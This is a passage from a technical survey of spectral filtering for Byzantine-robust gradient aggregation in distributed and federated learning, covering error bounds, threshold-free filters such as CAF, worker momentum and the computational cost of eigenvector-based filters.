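Steinhardt and colleagues try to reproduce each vector as a weighted average of all the vectors, instead of comparing every vector with one common mean. They limit how much any one vector may contribute to an average. A vector that such averages cannot reproduce gets a high outlier score.

Su and Xu (2019) give the steps for gradients in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*. For ε = 0.1, no vector may contribute more than about 1.19/n to any average. The false vectors together can then supply at most 12% of an average, so a false vector cannot be reproduced mostly from other false vectors, and one far from the honest vectors is hard to reproduce at all. The procedure finds a saddle point, where the averages minimize the errors and a mixture of directions maximizes them. Each vector's score is its squared error along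 the chosen directions. If the weighted sum of the scores exceeds 8nσ², the procedure reduces the weights as in step 6, drops every vector whose weight has fallen to one half or less, and repeats. Otherwise it returns the plain average of the remaining vectors.

For ε up to one quarter, the bias is at most a constant times σ√ε, the same order as for the ordinary filter. When the server measures error by ordinary distance, the saddle point adds little, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that an eigenvector-type computation and a filtering step can replace it. The saddle point's advantage is that it also works for other distances, such as the sum of absolute differences, which suits estimates of probabilities better. Ordinary distance is the natural choice for gradients, so the simpler filter seems preferable for them.

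### Filtering as a repeated game

The no-regret version keeps the scores but updates the weights differently. Hopkins and colleagues treat filtering as a game with many rounds. In each round, one player assigns weights to the vectors, and the other picks the direction with the largest variance under those weights. The first player's loss is the variance in that direction.

The weights always add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n). This cap is the weight each honest vector would have if the server averaged only the honest ones. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each weight by 1 − τᵢ/(2ρ), where ρ is a fixed number at least as large as any possible score. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again without exceeding the cap. A vector that loses weight in one round can regain it later, whereas the ordinary filter removes vectors permanently.

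The proof uses a standard result about this way of updating weights: over many rounds, the player's average loss is not much larger than that of any fixed set of weights chosen with hindsight. One such set gives equal weight to all honest vectors and none to the false ones, and it has low variance in every direction. The average top eigenvalue over all rounds must therefore be low, so at least one round had a low top eigenvalue. The algorithm returns the mean from the round with the lowest top eigenvalue.

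This argument replaces the custom bookkeeping of earlier proofs, but its constants are weak. It guarantees only that the top eigenvalue is at most 60 times the honest one, compared with the factor of 2.25 above. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the no-regret version also requires ε below one third, while the ordinary filter works up to one half. Hopkins and colleagues close that gap with a variant of their algorithm. They also show that the quantum entropy scores method, which examines many directions at once, fits the same framework.

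### The threshold problem

The stopping rule in most of these algorithms depends on σ², the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors. Zhu and colleagues, for example, stop the ordinary filter at 2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.81σ² for ε = 0.1, plus an allowance for sampling error. But the server receives the honest vectors mixed with false ones, and the scatter of gradients changes during training. Su and Xu note that calculating σ may require knowing the best parameters θ, which training is supposed to find.

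A wrong guess in either direction causes problems. If the honest variance is 1 but the server sets the threshold at 100, false vectors can lie 33 units out without triggering the filter, and the bias can reach 3.3. If the threshold is 0.5, the test fails even when every vector is honest, and the filter keeps discarding good vectors. The constants from the proofs can also work poorly in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the 2016 filter often removed no outliers in realistic settings because its steps were too conservative. They got good results only after tuning the cut-offs on data.

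*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents a filter that needs no threshold. In the paper's setting, participants add random noise to their gradients to protect their privacy, so facts about the honest vectors may be unavailable or too sensitive to reveal. The **Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter** (CAF) computes scores and reduces weights as in steps 5 and 6, but it has no stopping test based on λ. It continues until the total weight falls below (1 − 2ε)n, then returns the mean from the round with the smallest top eigenvalue.

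The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the top eigenvalue stayed above the threshold in every pass. Each pass would then remove at least as much false weight as honest weight. There is only εn of false weight, so the filter could remove at most 2εn in total, leaving at least (1 − 2ε)n. But every pass eliminates at least one vector, so the total weight falls below that level after about 2εn passes. So the top eigenvalue must be below the threshold in at least one pass. The server doesn't know the threshold, but the mean that CAF returns has a top eigenvalue at least as small as in that pass.

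From this Allouah and colleagues derive the bound

bias² ≤ 6ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² · σ².

For ε = 0.1, the bias is at most 0.92σ, while no rule can guarantee less than 0.35σ. The upper bound holds for any n vectors, without assumptions about their distribution. Exhaustive search over subsets provides the same kind of guarantee, but CAF needs only about 2εn passes, or about four when two of 20 machines are Byzantine.

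CAF combines two earlier ideas in a simple algorithm. Hopkins and colleagues returned the mean with the smallest top eigenvalue, although they still used σ² to set the number of rounds. Su and Xu mentioned a stopping rule that needs only ε.

CAF still needs an upper limit on ε, and a limit above the true value weakens the guarantee. If the server assumes ε = 0.3 when the true value is 0.1, the bound on the bias rises from 0.92σ to 2.8σ.

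Filtering without the threshold can also cause error when nobody attacks. In the earlier example where the median was wrong, nine tenths of the honest values are 0 and one tenth are 10/3. If the server uses ε = 0.1, the high values get the largest score in the first pass and lose all their weight. The remaining values are identical, so their variance is zero, and CAF returns 0 instead of the true mean, 1/3. A filter given the true variance would have stopped at once and returned the exact average, but without it the server cannot distinguish false values from rare honest ones.

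## What does spectral filtering guarantee for training?

A bound on the bias limits the damage in one round, but each later round starts from parameters that earlier biases have moved. To track the damage through to the final model, researchers treat the filtered average as an **inexact gradient**, the true gradient plus an error that the Byzantine machines can choose freely, up to length Δ. This ignores how the false vectors produce the error, but Gaucher and colleagues show that when honest machines send exact gradients of their own data, the simplification changes the final loss by at most a constant factor.

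### From one round to the final model

Suppose the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction, like a bowl without flat parts. (Here μ is a curvature, not a mean.) Suppose also that the curvature is at most L. Without errors, a step of size γ, where γ is at most 1/L, multiplies the distance r to the best parameters by at most 1 − γμ. An error of length Δ adds at most γΔ, so

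r_new ≤ (1 − γμ) · r + γΔ.

After T rounds this gives

r_T ≤ (1 − γμ)^T · r₀ + Δ/μ.

The first term quickly vanishes, leaving the second. If μ is 0.1, γ is 1 and Δ is 0.5, then 50 rounds remove all but 0.5% of the starting distance, but the errors can still keep the model 5 units from the best parameters. This happens if the bias always points along the direction of least curvature. At a distance of 5, the true gradient has length 0.5 and the bias cancels it. The loss is then ½ · 0.1 · 5² = 1.25 above its minimum, or in general Δ²/(2μ). Because the excess loss grows with the square of Δ, a rule whose bias is √d times larger can leave the loss d times further above the minimum.

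Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses. For a non-convex loss and γ = 1/L, each round lowers the loss by at least (‖true gradient‖² − Δ²)/(2L), so the model keeps improving as long as the true gradient is longer than Δ. The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so at least one of the first T rounds must satisfy

‖true gradient‖² ≤ 2L · (starting loss − lowest loss)/T + Δ².

Zhu and colleagues prove that filtered training keeps the excess loss below about 16r₀Δ when the loss is convex but may have flat parts. This bound shrinks only in proportion to Δ.

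### Saddle points

A small gradient does not prove that the model is near a minimum, because the gradient is also zero at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Ordinary gradient descent usually escapes a saddle point because a small random displacement along that direction grows from round to round. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that Byzantine machines can prevent this escape. Close to the saddle point the true gradient is smaller than Δ, so a permitted bias can cancel or reverse it and make training settle at a false minimum.

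Their remedy is to move the model further than the bias can push it back. When the aggregated gradient becomes shorter than 3Δ, the server moves the parameters by a random amount and trains for a limited number of rounds. If the parameters travel far enough, the old position was a saddle point, and training continues from the new one. If they stay close in every one of several attempts, the server outputs the old position. This test uses only the distance travelled, so the machines don't have to report the loss.

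The final gradient is then at most 4Δ long, and no algorithm that works only with inexact gradients can guarantee less than Δ/2. The guarantee about curvature is much weaker. It allows a downward curvature of at least

1900 · L · Δ^(2/5) · d^(1/5) · log(10/Δ),

so the dimension comes back even if Δ does not depend on it. The curvature can never be below −L anyway. With a million parameters, the bound therefore gives no information unless Δ is below about 10⁻¹⁵. Yin and colleagues made no attempt to find small constants, so this says little about how well the method works, but their theorem offers no real assurance for a large network.

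### How the error depends on the amount of data

The size of Δ depends on how many examples each machine has. Suppose each of the n machines holds k examples and uses all of them in every round. If the top eigenvalue for gradients of single examples is σ², it is σ²/k for the machines' vectors.

Reusing the same examples makes the proofs harder because, after the first round, the parameters depend on the data and on what the Byzantine machines sent. An attacker might steer the model to a point where the honest gradients are unusually scattered. The proofs therefore need a bound that, with high probability, holds simultaneously for every θ that training could reach, rather than only at one fixed θ.

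Su and Xu do this for strongly convex losses. They assume that the tails of the gradient distribution fall at least exponentially and that ε is at most one quarter. The distance to the best parameters then shrinks by a constant factor each round until it is of order

√(ε/k) + √(d/(nk)).

The theorem also requires the total number of examples, nk, to be at least of order d² · log⁸(nkd). For a million parameters, d² is 10¹², and the logarithmic factor is also more than 10¹². For lighter tails, like those of a normal distribution, about d examples are enough. Su and Xu say in a footnote that they do not use "high-dimension" to mean having many more parameters than examples.

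The table compares their result with later theorems about filtering. It gives each result's bound on the error in the gradient or, for Su and Xu, in the parameters, omitting σ, constants and logarithmic factors.

| Theorem | Loss | Assumption about gradients | Largest ε | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Xu | Strongly convex | Tails fall at least exponentially | 1/4 | √(ε/k) + √(d/(nk)) |
| Yin and colleagues | Non-convex | Tails fall as fast as a normal distribution's | 1/4 | √(ε/k) + √(d/(nk)) |
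| Zhu and colleagues, ordinary filter | All three kinds | Top eigenvalue at most σ² | Just under 1/2 | √(ε/k) + d/√(nk) |
| Zhu and colleagues, adjusted threshold | All three kinds | Top eigenvalue at most σ² | An unspecified constant | √(ε/k) + √(d/(nk)) |

Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat an error of √(ε/k) + √(d/(nk)) by more than a constant factor when the only assumption is a limit on the top eigenvalue. The second term is the sampling error of a gradient averaged over all nk examples, which is present even without an attack. It is larger than the first term whenever there are fewer Byzantine machines than parameters. This is always true for a large model, so an optimal filter gives an error of the same order as training without any Byzantine machines.

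The ordinary filter's proven sampling term is larger by a factor of √d. The median has the same term in this analysis, so for large d the proven rates of the two rules are equally poor. Zhu and colleagues remove the factor by changing the filter's threshold, but cannot then say how large ε may be. They also remove a remaining logarithmic factor by averaging the vectors in random groups before filtering. In their experiments the grouped versions did worse than the plain ones, and they suspect that grouping lowers the tolerated ε. With groups of two, 20 false vectors among 100 can corrupt 20 of the 50 groups, which doubles the false fraction from 20% to 40%.

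### Unequal data

These results assume that all machines draw examples from the same distribution. This is false on phones, since people write about different things and in different languages. Honest vectors then differ even when every machine computes its gradient exactly, and using more examples per round doesn't bring them closer together.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, make no assumption about where the data come from. They require only that each machine's exact gradient lies within a distance G of the average over all machines. Each machine estimates its gradient from b random examples, whose gradients have total variance at most V, and the server applies the saddle-point filter described earlier. For ε somewhat below one quarter, the squared error in the gradient is at most of order

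G² + (V/b) · (1 + d/n).

Larger samples reduce the second term but not G². The bound also multiplies the total variance V by d/n. When the noise is equal in all directions, V already contains a factor of d, so the bound is far too pessimistic.

The theorem also requires many machines. Its chance of failure can grow with every round, and with 100 machines and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of success is zero by the second round. With tens of thousands of machines, the guarantee lasts for thousands of rounds. If every machine uses all its data in every round, the result holds with certainty for any n and d, and the squared error is of order G².

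Some error is unavoidable, because a Byzantine machine can imitate an honest one with unusual data in every round. Gaucher and colleagues let the average squared distance between the machines' gradients and their mean be as large as G² + B²‖true gradient‖², since machines often disagree more when the model is far from its best parameters. They cite a lower bound on the excess loss for every algorithm:

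(G²/(8μ)) · ε/(1 − (2 + B²)ε).

No guarantee is possible once the fraction ε of Byzantine machines exceeds 1/(2 + B²). If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, B² can be as high as 18, and in the worst case training then fails when 5% of the machines are Byzantine.

Here too, G² is a total variance and can hide a dependence on the dimension d. Gaucher and colleagues therefore repeat their analysis for CAF, the filter without a threshold. Assuming that the honest machines' losses have similar curvature, they show that the error depends on the top eigenvalue of the covariance of the honest gradients at the best parameters. This improves the bound by a factor of up to √d when the variance of the honest gradients is nearly the same in every direction.

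The bound on the bias can improve by a factor of √d only if there are more machines than parameters. With 100 machines, the total variance is at most 99 times the top eigenvalue, so the bound improves by a factor of less than 10, however large the model is.

### Fewer machines than parameters

A filter's "dimension-free" bound uses the top eigenvalue of the covariance of the honest vectors the server received, not of the distribution they were drawn from. When n is smaller than d, this eigenvalue grows with d/n.

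Take 100 honest vectors with 10,000 coordinates and variance 1 in every direction. Each has a squared length of about 10,000, so it contributes about 100 to the average squared length along its own direction. The exact result comes from random-matrix theory. As *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) sets out, the eigenvalues of pure noise extend up to

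σ² · (1 + √(d/n))²,

which is 11² = 121 in this case. The top eigenvalue of the sample is 121 times the true variance.

Suppose now that 10 of the 100 vectors are false and consist of ordinary noise plus 10 units along one direction. In the earlier example with a million machines, the same attack raised the variance in that direction by 9, and the filter found it at once. With 100 machines, the filter misses it. Added variance shows up in the top eigenvalue only if it is larger than σ²√(d/n), which is 10 here but was 0.1 with a million machines. Researchers call this limit the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who discovered it. Below it, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, no eigenvalue separates from those of the noise. The top eigenvector is then nearly orthogonal to the attacker's direction.

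Above the limit, the filter quickly becomes effective. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) gives a formula for the top eigenvalue. For noise of variance 1 and an added variance a, it is

(1 + a) · (1 + (d/n)/a).

If the false vectors lie 20 units out, a is 36 and the top eigenvalue is 140, which is above 121. The same theory implies that the false vectors then account for about 82% of the total score.

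An attacker can do better by leaving out the noise. Suppose the 10 false vectors are identical and lie at a distance s from the honest mean, in a direction in which the honest vectors do not vary. They add a variance of 0.09s² in that direction. The 90 honest vectors produce a variance of about 120 in some other direction, so the false vectors do not determine the top eigenvector until s exceeds 36. The false vectors can therefore shift the plain average by 3.6 before the top eigenvector aligns with their direction.

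The guarantee for CAF still holds, but it is weak. The top eigenvalue of the 90 honest vectors is about 133, so the bias is at most 0.92 · √133 = 10.6. The coordinate-wise median can have a bias of 14 or more in this setting. For much larger d, both the filter's bound and the median's possible bias grow like √d. The filter improves on the median by a factor that grows with √n.

Even without an attack, sampling error puts the average of 90 honest vectors about 10.5 from the true gradient, so under this bound the Byzantine machines can at most roughly double the error in a single round. But their bias can add up over many rounds, because an attacker can keep it pointing the same way while the sampling error changes direction at random.

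A filter with a threshold may do worse than the median. Zhu and colleagues' threshold for the ordinary filter includes an allowance for sampling error of order d · log(d)/(εn). For 100 machines, 10,000 parameters and a 1% chance of failure, the threshold is about 39,000, while the honest top eigenvalue is around 130. False vectors could therefore move the average by 66 before the filter removed anything.

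CAF avoids this problem, but with very few machines it may filter out nothing. When d is far larger than n, honest vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long, and the top eigenvalue of their covariance is about d/n. Removing one vector raises it to about d/(n − 1). CAF returns the mean from the pass with the smallest top eigenvalue, so unless the false vectors stand out, it returns the plain average of all the vectors it received.

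There is some experimental evidence for this regime. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which filters did well under every attack, 20 of the 100 machines were Byzantine, and the server filtered 1,000 coordinates at a time, so each filter had ten times as many dimensions as vectors. The variance limit was set to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ rather than calculated from the honest gradients. None of the attacks aimed specifically at filters, and two targeted Krum and the trimmed mean. A test with false vectors placed just below the detection limit would be more informative.

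### The error floor for rules without memory

All the filters described so far look only at the current round's vectors and forget who sent them. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any such method has an error that no amount of training removes. A one-parameter example shows why. Consider two situations:

- All machines are honest. In each round, each machine sends θ with probability 0.9 and θ − 10/3 with probability 0.1. The average gradient is θ − 1/3, so the best parameter is 1/3.
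- A tenth of the machines are Byzantine and always send θ − 10/3. The honest machines always send θ, so the best parameter is 0.

In both situations the server receives roughly nine values of θ for every value of θ − 10/3. If it ignores which machine sent each value, it can't tell the situations apart, and the value it settles on is at least 1/6 away from the best parameter in one of them. A server that records the senders can tell them apart, because after 100 rounds either every machine has sent the low value about ten times, or the same tenth of the machines has sent it every time.

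In general, for some strongly convex loss the excess loss is at least of order

εσ²/μ

after any number of rounds. The proof requires at least 4(1 + log T) Byzantine machines for T rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so that they can imitate the random number of low values in each round. Here σ² limits the total variance, which is the same as the top eigenvalue in an example with one parameter.

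Filters come close to this limit. For CAF, the squared bias is at most a constant times εσ², where σ² is the top eigenvalue, and dividing by 2μ gives an excess loss of the same order as the limit. A better filter could therefore improve only the constant. Larger samples help because they reduce σ², the variance of the vectors the machines send, which is why the error in Su and Xu's theorem shrinks as k grows.

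The floor rises as μ falls because a nearly flat loss has little gradient to oppose the bias. For example, if the server takes 1,000 steps of size 0.01 over a flat stretch, the bias of 3.6 from the attack with identical vectors moves the model 36 units in the attacker's direction. The honest noise moves it only about 0.03 units in that direction, even though the whole noise vector in a single round is three times as long as the bias.

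### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each machine sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_new = (1 − α) · m + α · g.

With a small α, the average includes many past rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging divides its variance by (2 − α)/α, which is 19 for α = 0.1. Averaging does not reduce a bias that always points the same way.

Momentum also makes attacks easier to detect when there are few machines. In the example with 100 machines, it lowers the top eigenvalue of the noise from 121 to 6.4. The false vectors 10 units out still add a variance of 9, which now raises the top eigenvalue to about 14. An attacker who sends identical vectors also has to reduce the shift, which lowers the bias from 3.6 to about 0.8. The calculation assumes that the true gradient barely changes over the rounds being averaged, so the server has to take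 small steps. Karimireddy and colleagues set α to 8Lγ, where γ is the step size, so an α of 0.1 means a step size of only 1/(80L).

They prove that momentum removes the floor for any aggregation rule whose squared bias is at most a constant times ε times the average squared distance between honest vectors. For non-convex losses, the average squared length of the true gradient then falls to zero at a rate of

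√((σ²/T) · (1/n + ε)).

CAF meets this condition because the top eigenvalue is never larger than the total variance. For ε up to 0.1, the constant is about 4.2. Momentum therefore removes the floor for filtering, at least when all machines have the same kind of data and the Byzantine machines stay the same throughout training. It gives no such protection in the settings of Su and Xu and of Data and Diggavi, where the set of Byzantine machines can change between rounds.

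The theorem defines σ² as a total variance, so it does not show that a filter trains better than another rule that meets the same condition. Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum with five rules on CIFAR-10, and it generally helped all of them, but none was a spectral filter. Allouah and colleagues combine momentum with a spectral filter in CAFCOR, where each machine sends the momentum of its gradients, including privacy noise, to a server that runs CAF. That noise is equal in all directions, which favours a filter over rules that depend on total variance. On the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, CAFCOR clearly outperformed private training methods that don't use shared randomness between machines.

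Momentum does not help with unequal data, because the differences between machines persist from round to round, as a steady attack does. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) therefore recommends averaging vectors in small groups, or with their nearest neighbours, before applying a robust rule. This mainly benefits rules such as Krum, whose error stays large even when ε is small. CAF's squared bias already shrinks in proportion to ε, so this averaging helps a filter less. The lower bound of order εG²/μ applies with or without the averaging.

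## Where does the quadratic cost come from, and can it be avoided?

Several papers describe spectral filtering as too slow for large models, but they give different running times. Karimireddy and colleagues describe rules of this kind as "quadratic in dimensions per round". Choudhary and colleagues say that finding the top eigenvector takes O(d³) time and argue that this bottleneck is fundamental. Lee and colleagues say that all earlier rules with a dimension-free bound take Ω(nd²) time. By contrast, *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives a running time of Õ(nd) for a single pass of the filter, not much more than the time needed to read the vectors.

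These figures refer to different programs and different numbers of machines. With 100 machines, a server can run the filter in time proportional to d and get the same output, apart from rounding, as it would by computing the whole covariance matrix.

### Two explanations for nd²

The expression nd² appears in several papers, but not always for the same reason. Lee and colleagues assume the server works on the d-by-d covariance matrix. Approximating the top eigenvector then takes O(d² log d) operations, and the filter may do this 2εn times. For a fixed ε, the total is about nd².

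Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018) point out in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* that the filter needs only power iteration, which takes Õ(nd) time per pass. Their total is still nd² because the number of passes can grow in proportion to d. The other calculation reaches the same total with about n passes that each take d² time. A server can always avoid forming the d × d covariance matrix, but the number of passes depends on what the attacker sends.

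The cubic figures come from a full eigendecomposition, which finds all d eigenvectors. Choudhary and colleagues refer to a NumPy routine that does this, although the filter uses only one eigenvector. They put the running time of the whole filter at Õ(εn²d³), while Lee and colleagues put it at Õ(εnd³). The second figure matches 2εn passes of d³ operations each. Cheng and colleagues also give a running time of Ω(d³) for the methods of Lai and colleagues and of Steinhardt and colleagues. Lai's method has more reason to use a full decomposition, because it needs many eigenvectors to repeatedly split the space in half.

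### The size of the covariance matrix

Suppose n = 100 machines train a model with d = 10⁹ parameters and store every number in four bytes. The gradients contain 10¹¹ numbers and take up 400 gigabytes. The covariance matrix has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up 4 exabytes, ten million times as much. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half of it is enough, but that still takes 2 exabytes. Computing the matrix takes nd² = 10²⁰ multiplications, and a full eigendecomposition takes around d³ = 10²⁷ operations.

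Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. If the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, the same computation for a billion parameters would take nearly five billion years.

Nearly all of this work is wasted, because the vectors from 100 machines vary in at most 99 independent directions. At least 999,999,901 of the matrix's billion eigenvalues are therefore zero. The matrix adds no information to the 400 gigabytes of gradients.

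### Power iteration without the matrix

Power iteration starts with a random direction u, replaces it with Σu, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches u most along the top eigenvector, so u gradually turns towards it.

If the server has stored Σ, each multiplication takes d² operations. But the server can compute the same product directly from the vectors:

1. For each vector, compute its position along u, which is pᵢ = (gᵢ − μ) · u.
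2. Multiply each deviation from the mean by its position and average the results: Σu = (p₁(g₁ − μ) + … + pₙ(gₙ − μ))/n.

In matrix terms, the server multiplies u by the table of deviations and then by the table's transpose. Each product takes nd multiplications. With 100 machines and a billion parameters, the total is 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications instead of 10¹⁸, or five million times fewer.

The four vectors from the first section, (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), show how this works. Their deviations from the mean are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With u = (1, 0) as the starting direction, their positions along u are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Multiplying each deviation by its position and averaging the results gives (2.5, 1.5), which is the first column of the covariance matrix. The ratio of the second coordinate to the first is 0.6. It rises to 0.88 after another step and to 0.97 after a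 third, approaching 1, the ratio for the rising diagonal.

Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, but this matters little for the filter because the variance along either eigenvector is then close to the maximum. With 100 vectors, the first step removes every component of u outside the 99 directions in which the vectors vary, so the number of further steps depends on log n rather than log d. About 30 steps are usually enough.

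A pass then takes about 6 × 10¹² multiplications for a billion parameters. For the 10,000 parameters in Choudhary and colleagues' timing, it takes 6 × 10⁷, compared with 10¹² for d³. At the same speed per operation, the server would need about 0.01 seconds instead of 150.

### The matrix of inner products

The server can compute the inner product of every pair of vectors once and store the results in an n-by-n matrix, so that it doesn't have to go back to the long vectors in every pass. Computing the matrix takes n²d multiplications. For 100 machines, the matrix has 10,000 entries and takes up 40 kilobytes.

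Let K be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is (gᵢ − μ) · (gⱼ − μ). If X is the table with the deviations as its rows, then K is XXᵀ, while the covariance matrix Σ is XᵀX/n. These two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from the factor n. If w is an eigenvector of K with length 1 and eigenvalue nλ, then λ is an eigenvalue of Σ, and its eigenvector is

v = Xᵀw/√(nλ).

The filter does not even need to compute v. What it needs are the positions of the vectors along v, and these are the entries of

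Xv = XXᵀw/√(nλ) = √(nλ) · w.

The score of vector i is therefore nλwᵢ². In the example with four vectors, K has two 2×2 blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One block has 8 on the diagonal and −8 off it, and the other has 2 and −2. The top eigenvalue of K is 16, which is n times the top variance of 4, and w is (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The scores are then 8, 8, 0 and 0, the same as the squared distances along the rising diagonal.

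When the filter changes the weights, the mean moves, but the inner products gᵢ · gⱼ stay the same. Let C be the sum of the weights, and let aᵢ be the inner product of gᵢ with the new mean. The server gets aᵢ by averaging row i of the stored matrix with the new weights, and it gets the mean's squared length b by averaging the aᵢ in the same way. The new inner products of deviations are then

gᵢ · gⱼ − aᵢ − aⱼ + b.

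The server multiplies each inner product by √(cᵢcⱼ) and finds the top eigenvector w of the resulting matrix, whose eigenvalue is Cλ. It then gives vector i the score Cλwᵢ²/cᵢ. With an exact decomposition, a pass takes about n³ operations, or about a million for 100 machines. The server needs the long vectors again only to compute the final weighted average.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in the distribution of a data stream, uses a filter of this kind when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. The filter's scores also have the form wᵢ²/cᵢ, but it first subtracts d times each vector's weight from that vector's diagonal entry, because d is the typical squared length of a noise vector with variance 1 in every coordinate. The paper allows O(n²d) time for every pass, but a server that keeps the inner products needs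 that much time only once.

The table compares the main operations for 100 machines and a billion parameters.

| Operation | Growth | Approximate number of multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the covariance matrix | nd² | 10²⁰ |
| Fully decompose the covariance matrix | d³ | 10²⁷ |
| One power-iteration step with the stored matrix | d² | 10¹⁸ |
| One power-iteration step with the vectors | nd | 2 × 10¹¹ |
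| Compute all inner products | n²d | 10¹³ |
| One later pass using the inner products | n³ | 10⁶ |

The 400 gigabytes of gradients can also be split across computers. An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so 100 computers can each take ten million coordinates of every vector, or 4 gigabytes each. Each computer calculates a 100-by-100 matrix of inner products from its coordinates, and these matrices add up to exactly the matrix for the whole vectors. One computer then runs the filter on the sum and sends the final weights to the others, and each computer uses them to average its own coordinates.

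If all the vectors have a large part in common, rounding errors in the inner products can hide the differences between them. Subtracting the same reference vector, such as the previous round's output, from all of them reduces this problem without changing the covariance.

This filter takes about as much computation as Krum, which also compares every pair of vectors. Krum's squared distances can be computed from the same matrix of inner products, since ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = gᵢ · gᵢ + gⱼ · gⱼ − 2gᵢ · gⱼ. The computation is therefore quadratic in d only if a program forms the covariance matrix, and there is no reason to form it when there are few machines.

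With more machines, computing every inner product may not be the best choice, because the number of multiplications grows with n². Power iteration on the vectors takes 60nd multiplications per pass if each pass has 30 steps, so computing the inner products saves work only if the filter needs more than about n/60 passes. With 100 machines, two passes are enough. With 6,500 phones in a round, the filter would need more than 100 passes, so power iteration on the vectors may well take less computation.

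### How many passes can an attacker force?

An attacker can prolong the filtering by spreading the false vectors over many directions. In the earlier example with a million machines, 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, honest vectors have variance 1 in every direction and lengths of about 100. The attacker chooses 100 perpendicular directions and places 1,000 false vectors along each, all with lengths of about 100. Each group makes up a thousandth of all the vectors, so it adds a variance of about 0.001 · 100² = 10 in its own direction.

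If the vectors' lengths differ slightly between groups, the top eigenvector lies almost exactly along one of these directions. The 1,000 false vectors in that direction get very high scores, but the other 99,000 are perpendicular to it and get scores near zero. A filter that computes the top eigenvector accurately therefore removes one group per pass and needs about 100 passes.

The number of directions an attacker can use grows with d. With ten times as many parameters, honest vectors are √10 times as long, so false ones can be too. A tenth as many false vectors can then add the same variance along a direction as before, so the attacker can use ten times as many directions. In this example the filter needs about d/100 passes, and each pass takes at least nd operations, so the total computation grows like nd².

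If half of each group of these false vectors lies on either side of the mean, they cancel in the average and the only damage is the server's lost time. Dong and colleagues used false vectors arranged this way in 128 dimensions to compare methods of scoring outliers. As the number of directions grew, scores based only on the top eigenvector fell further behind scores that combined many directions. Their near-linear algorithm uses combined scores to reduce the number of passes to a power of log d.

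However, the attacker needs at least one false vector for each direction. If 10 of 100 machines are Byzantine, their vectors can fill at most 10 directions, even if the model has a trillion parameters. Each pass of the filter also removes all the weight from the vector with the highest score, so there can be at most n passes. Lee and colleagues stop after 2εn, which is 20 here. Once the inner products are known, 20 passes take about 2 × 10⁷ operations, which is negligible beside the 10¹³ needed to compute the inner products.

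Data and Diggavi reach a similar conclusion for the saddle-point procedure. They note that finding the top eigenvector from a d-by-d matrix would take O(d³) time, and instead apply a singular value decomposition to the d-by-n table of gradients, which takes O(dn · min(d, n)). Their procedure also eliminates at least one vector per pass, so it needs O(n) passes and a total time of

O(dn² · min(d, n)).

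When n is smaller than d, this is O(n³d), or about 10¹⁵ operations for 100 machines and a billion parameters. The cost is linear in d but has one more factor of n than the calculation with stored inner products, because the method decomposes the long table again in every pass. The weighted averages in the saddle-point procedure are combinations of the received vectors, so a server could compute the procedure's errors from the inner products too.

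Karimireddy and colleagues cite Data and Diggavi's method among those whose cost is quadratic in the number of parameters. According to Data and Diggavi's own analysis, however, the cost is not quadratic when there are fewer machines than parameters.

In the no-regret version of the filter, n does not limit the number of rounds, because the filter can give weight back to a vector that has lost it. Choudhary and colleagues list its time as Õ((n + d³)d), which seems to allow for about d rounds. That many rounds of power iteration on the vectors would take nd² operations, which is quadratic in d even when n is small. With the inner products, each round takes at most about n³ operations, so the total is at most about n²d + n³d, which is again linear in d.

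In the worst case, the ordinary filter therefore takes nd² time when there are enough machines to fill a number of directions proportional to d. With few machines, it takes n²d time.

### When there are more vectors than parameters

Research on robust statistics usually assumes that n is larger than d, because the best error bounds require it. Cheng and colleagues need about d/ε² vectors when the data's tails fall as fast as a normal distribution's, and about (d log d)/ε when only the variance is bounded. With a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the first figure is 10¹¹ vectors, which would contain 10²⁰ numbers and take up 400 exabytes.

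Any method that reads all these numbers, including the plain average, takes time at least quadratic in d. Counting operations in terms of d alone therefore makes the problem look harder than it is relative to its input size. The assumption that n is at least d/ε also explains why Cheng and colleagues call one version of the filter cubic. They give its time as Ω(n²d), the same expression as for the inner products, which becomes Ω(d³/ε²) under that assumption.

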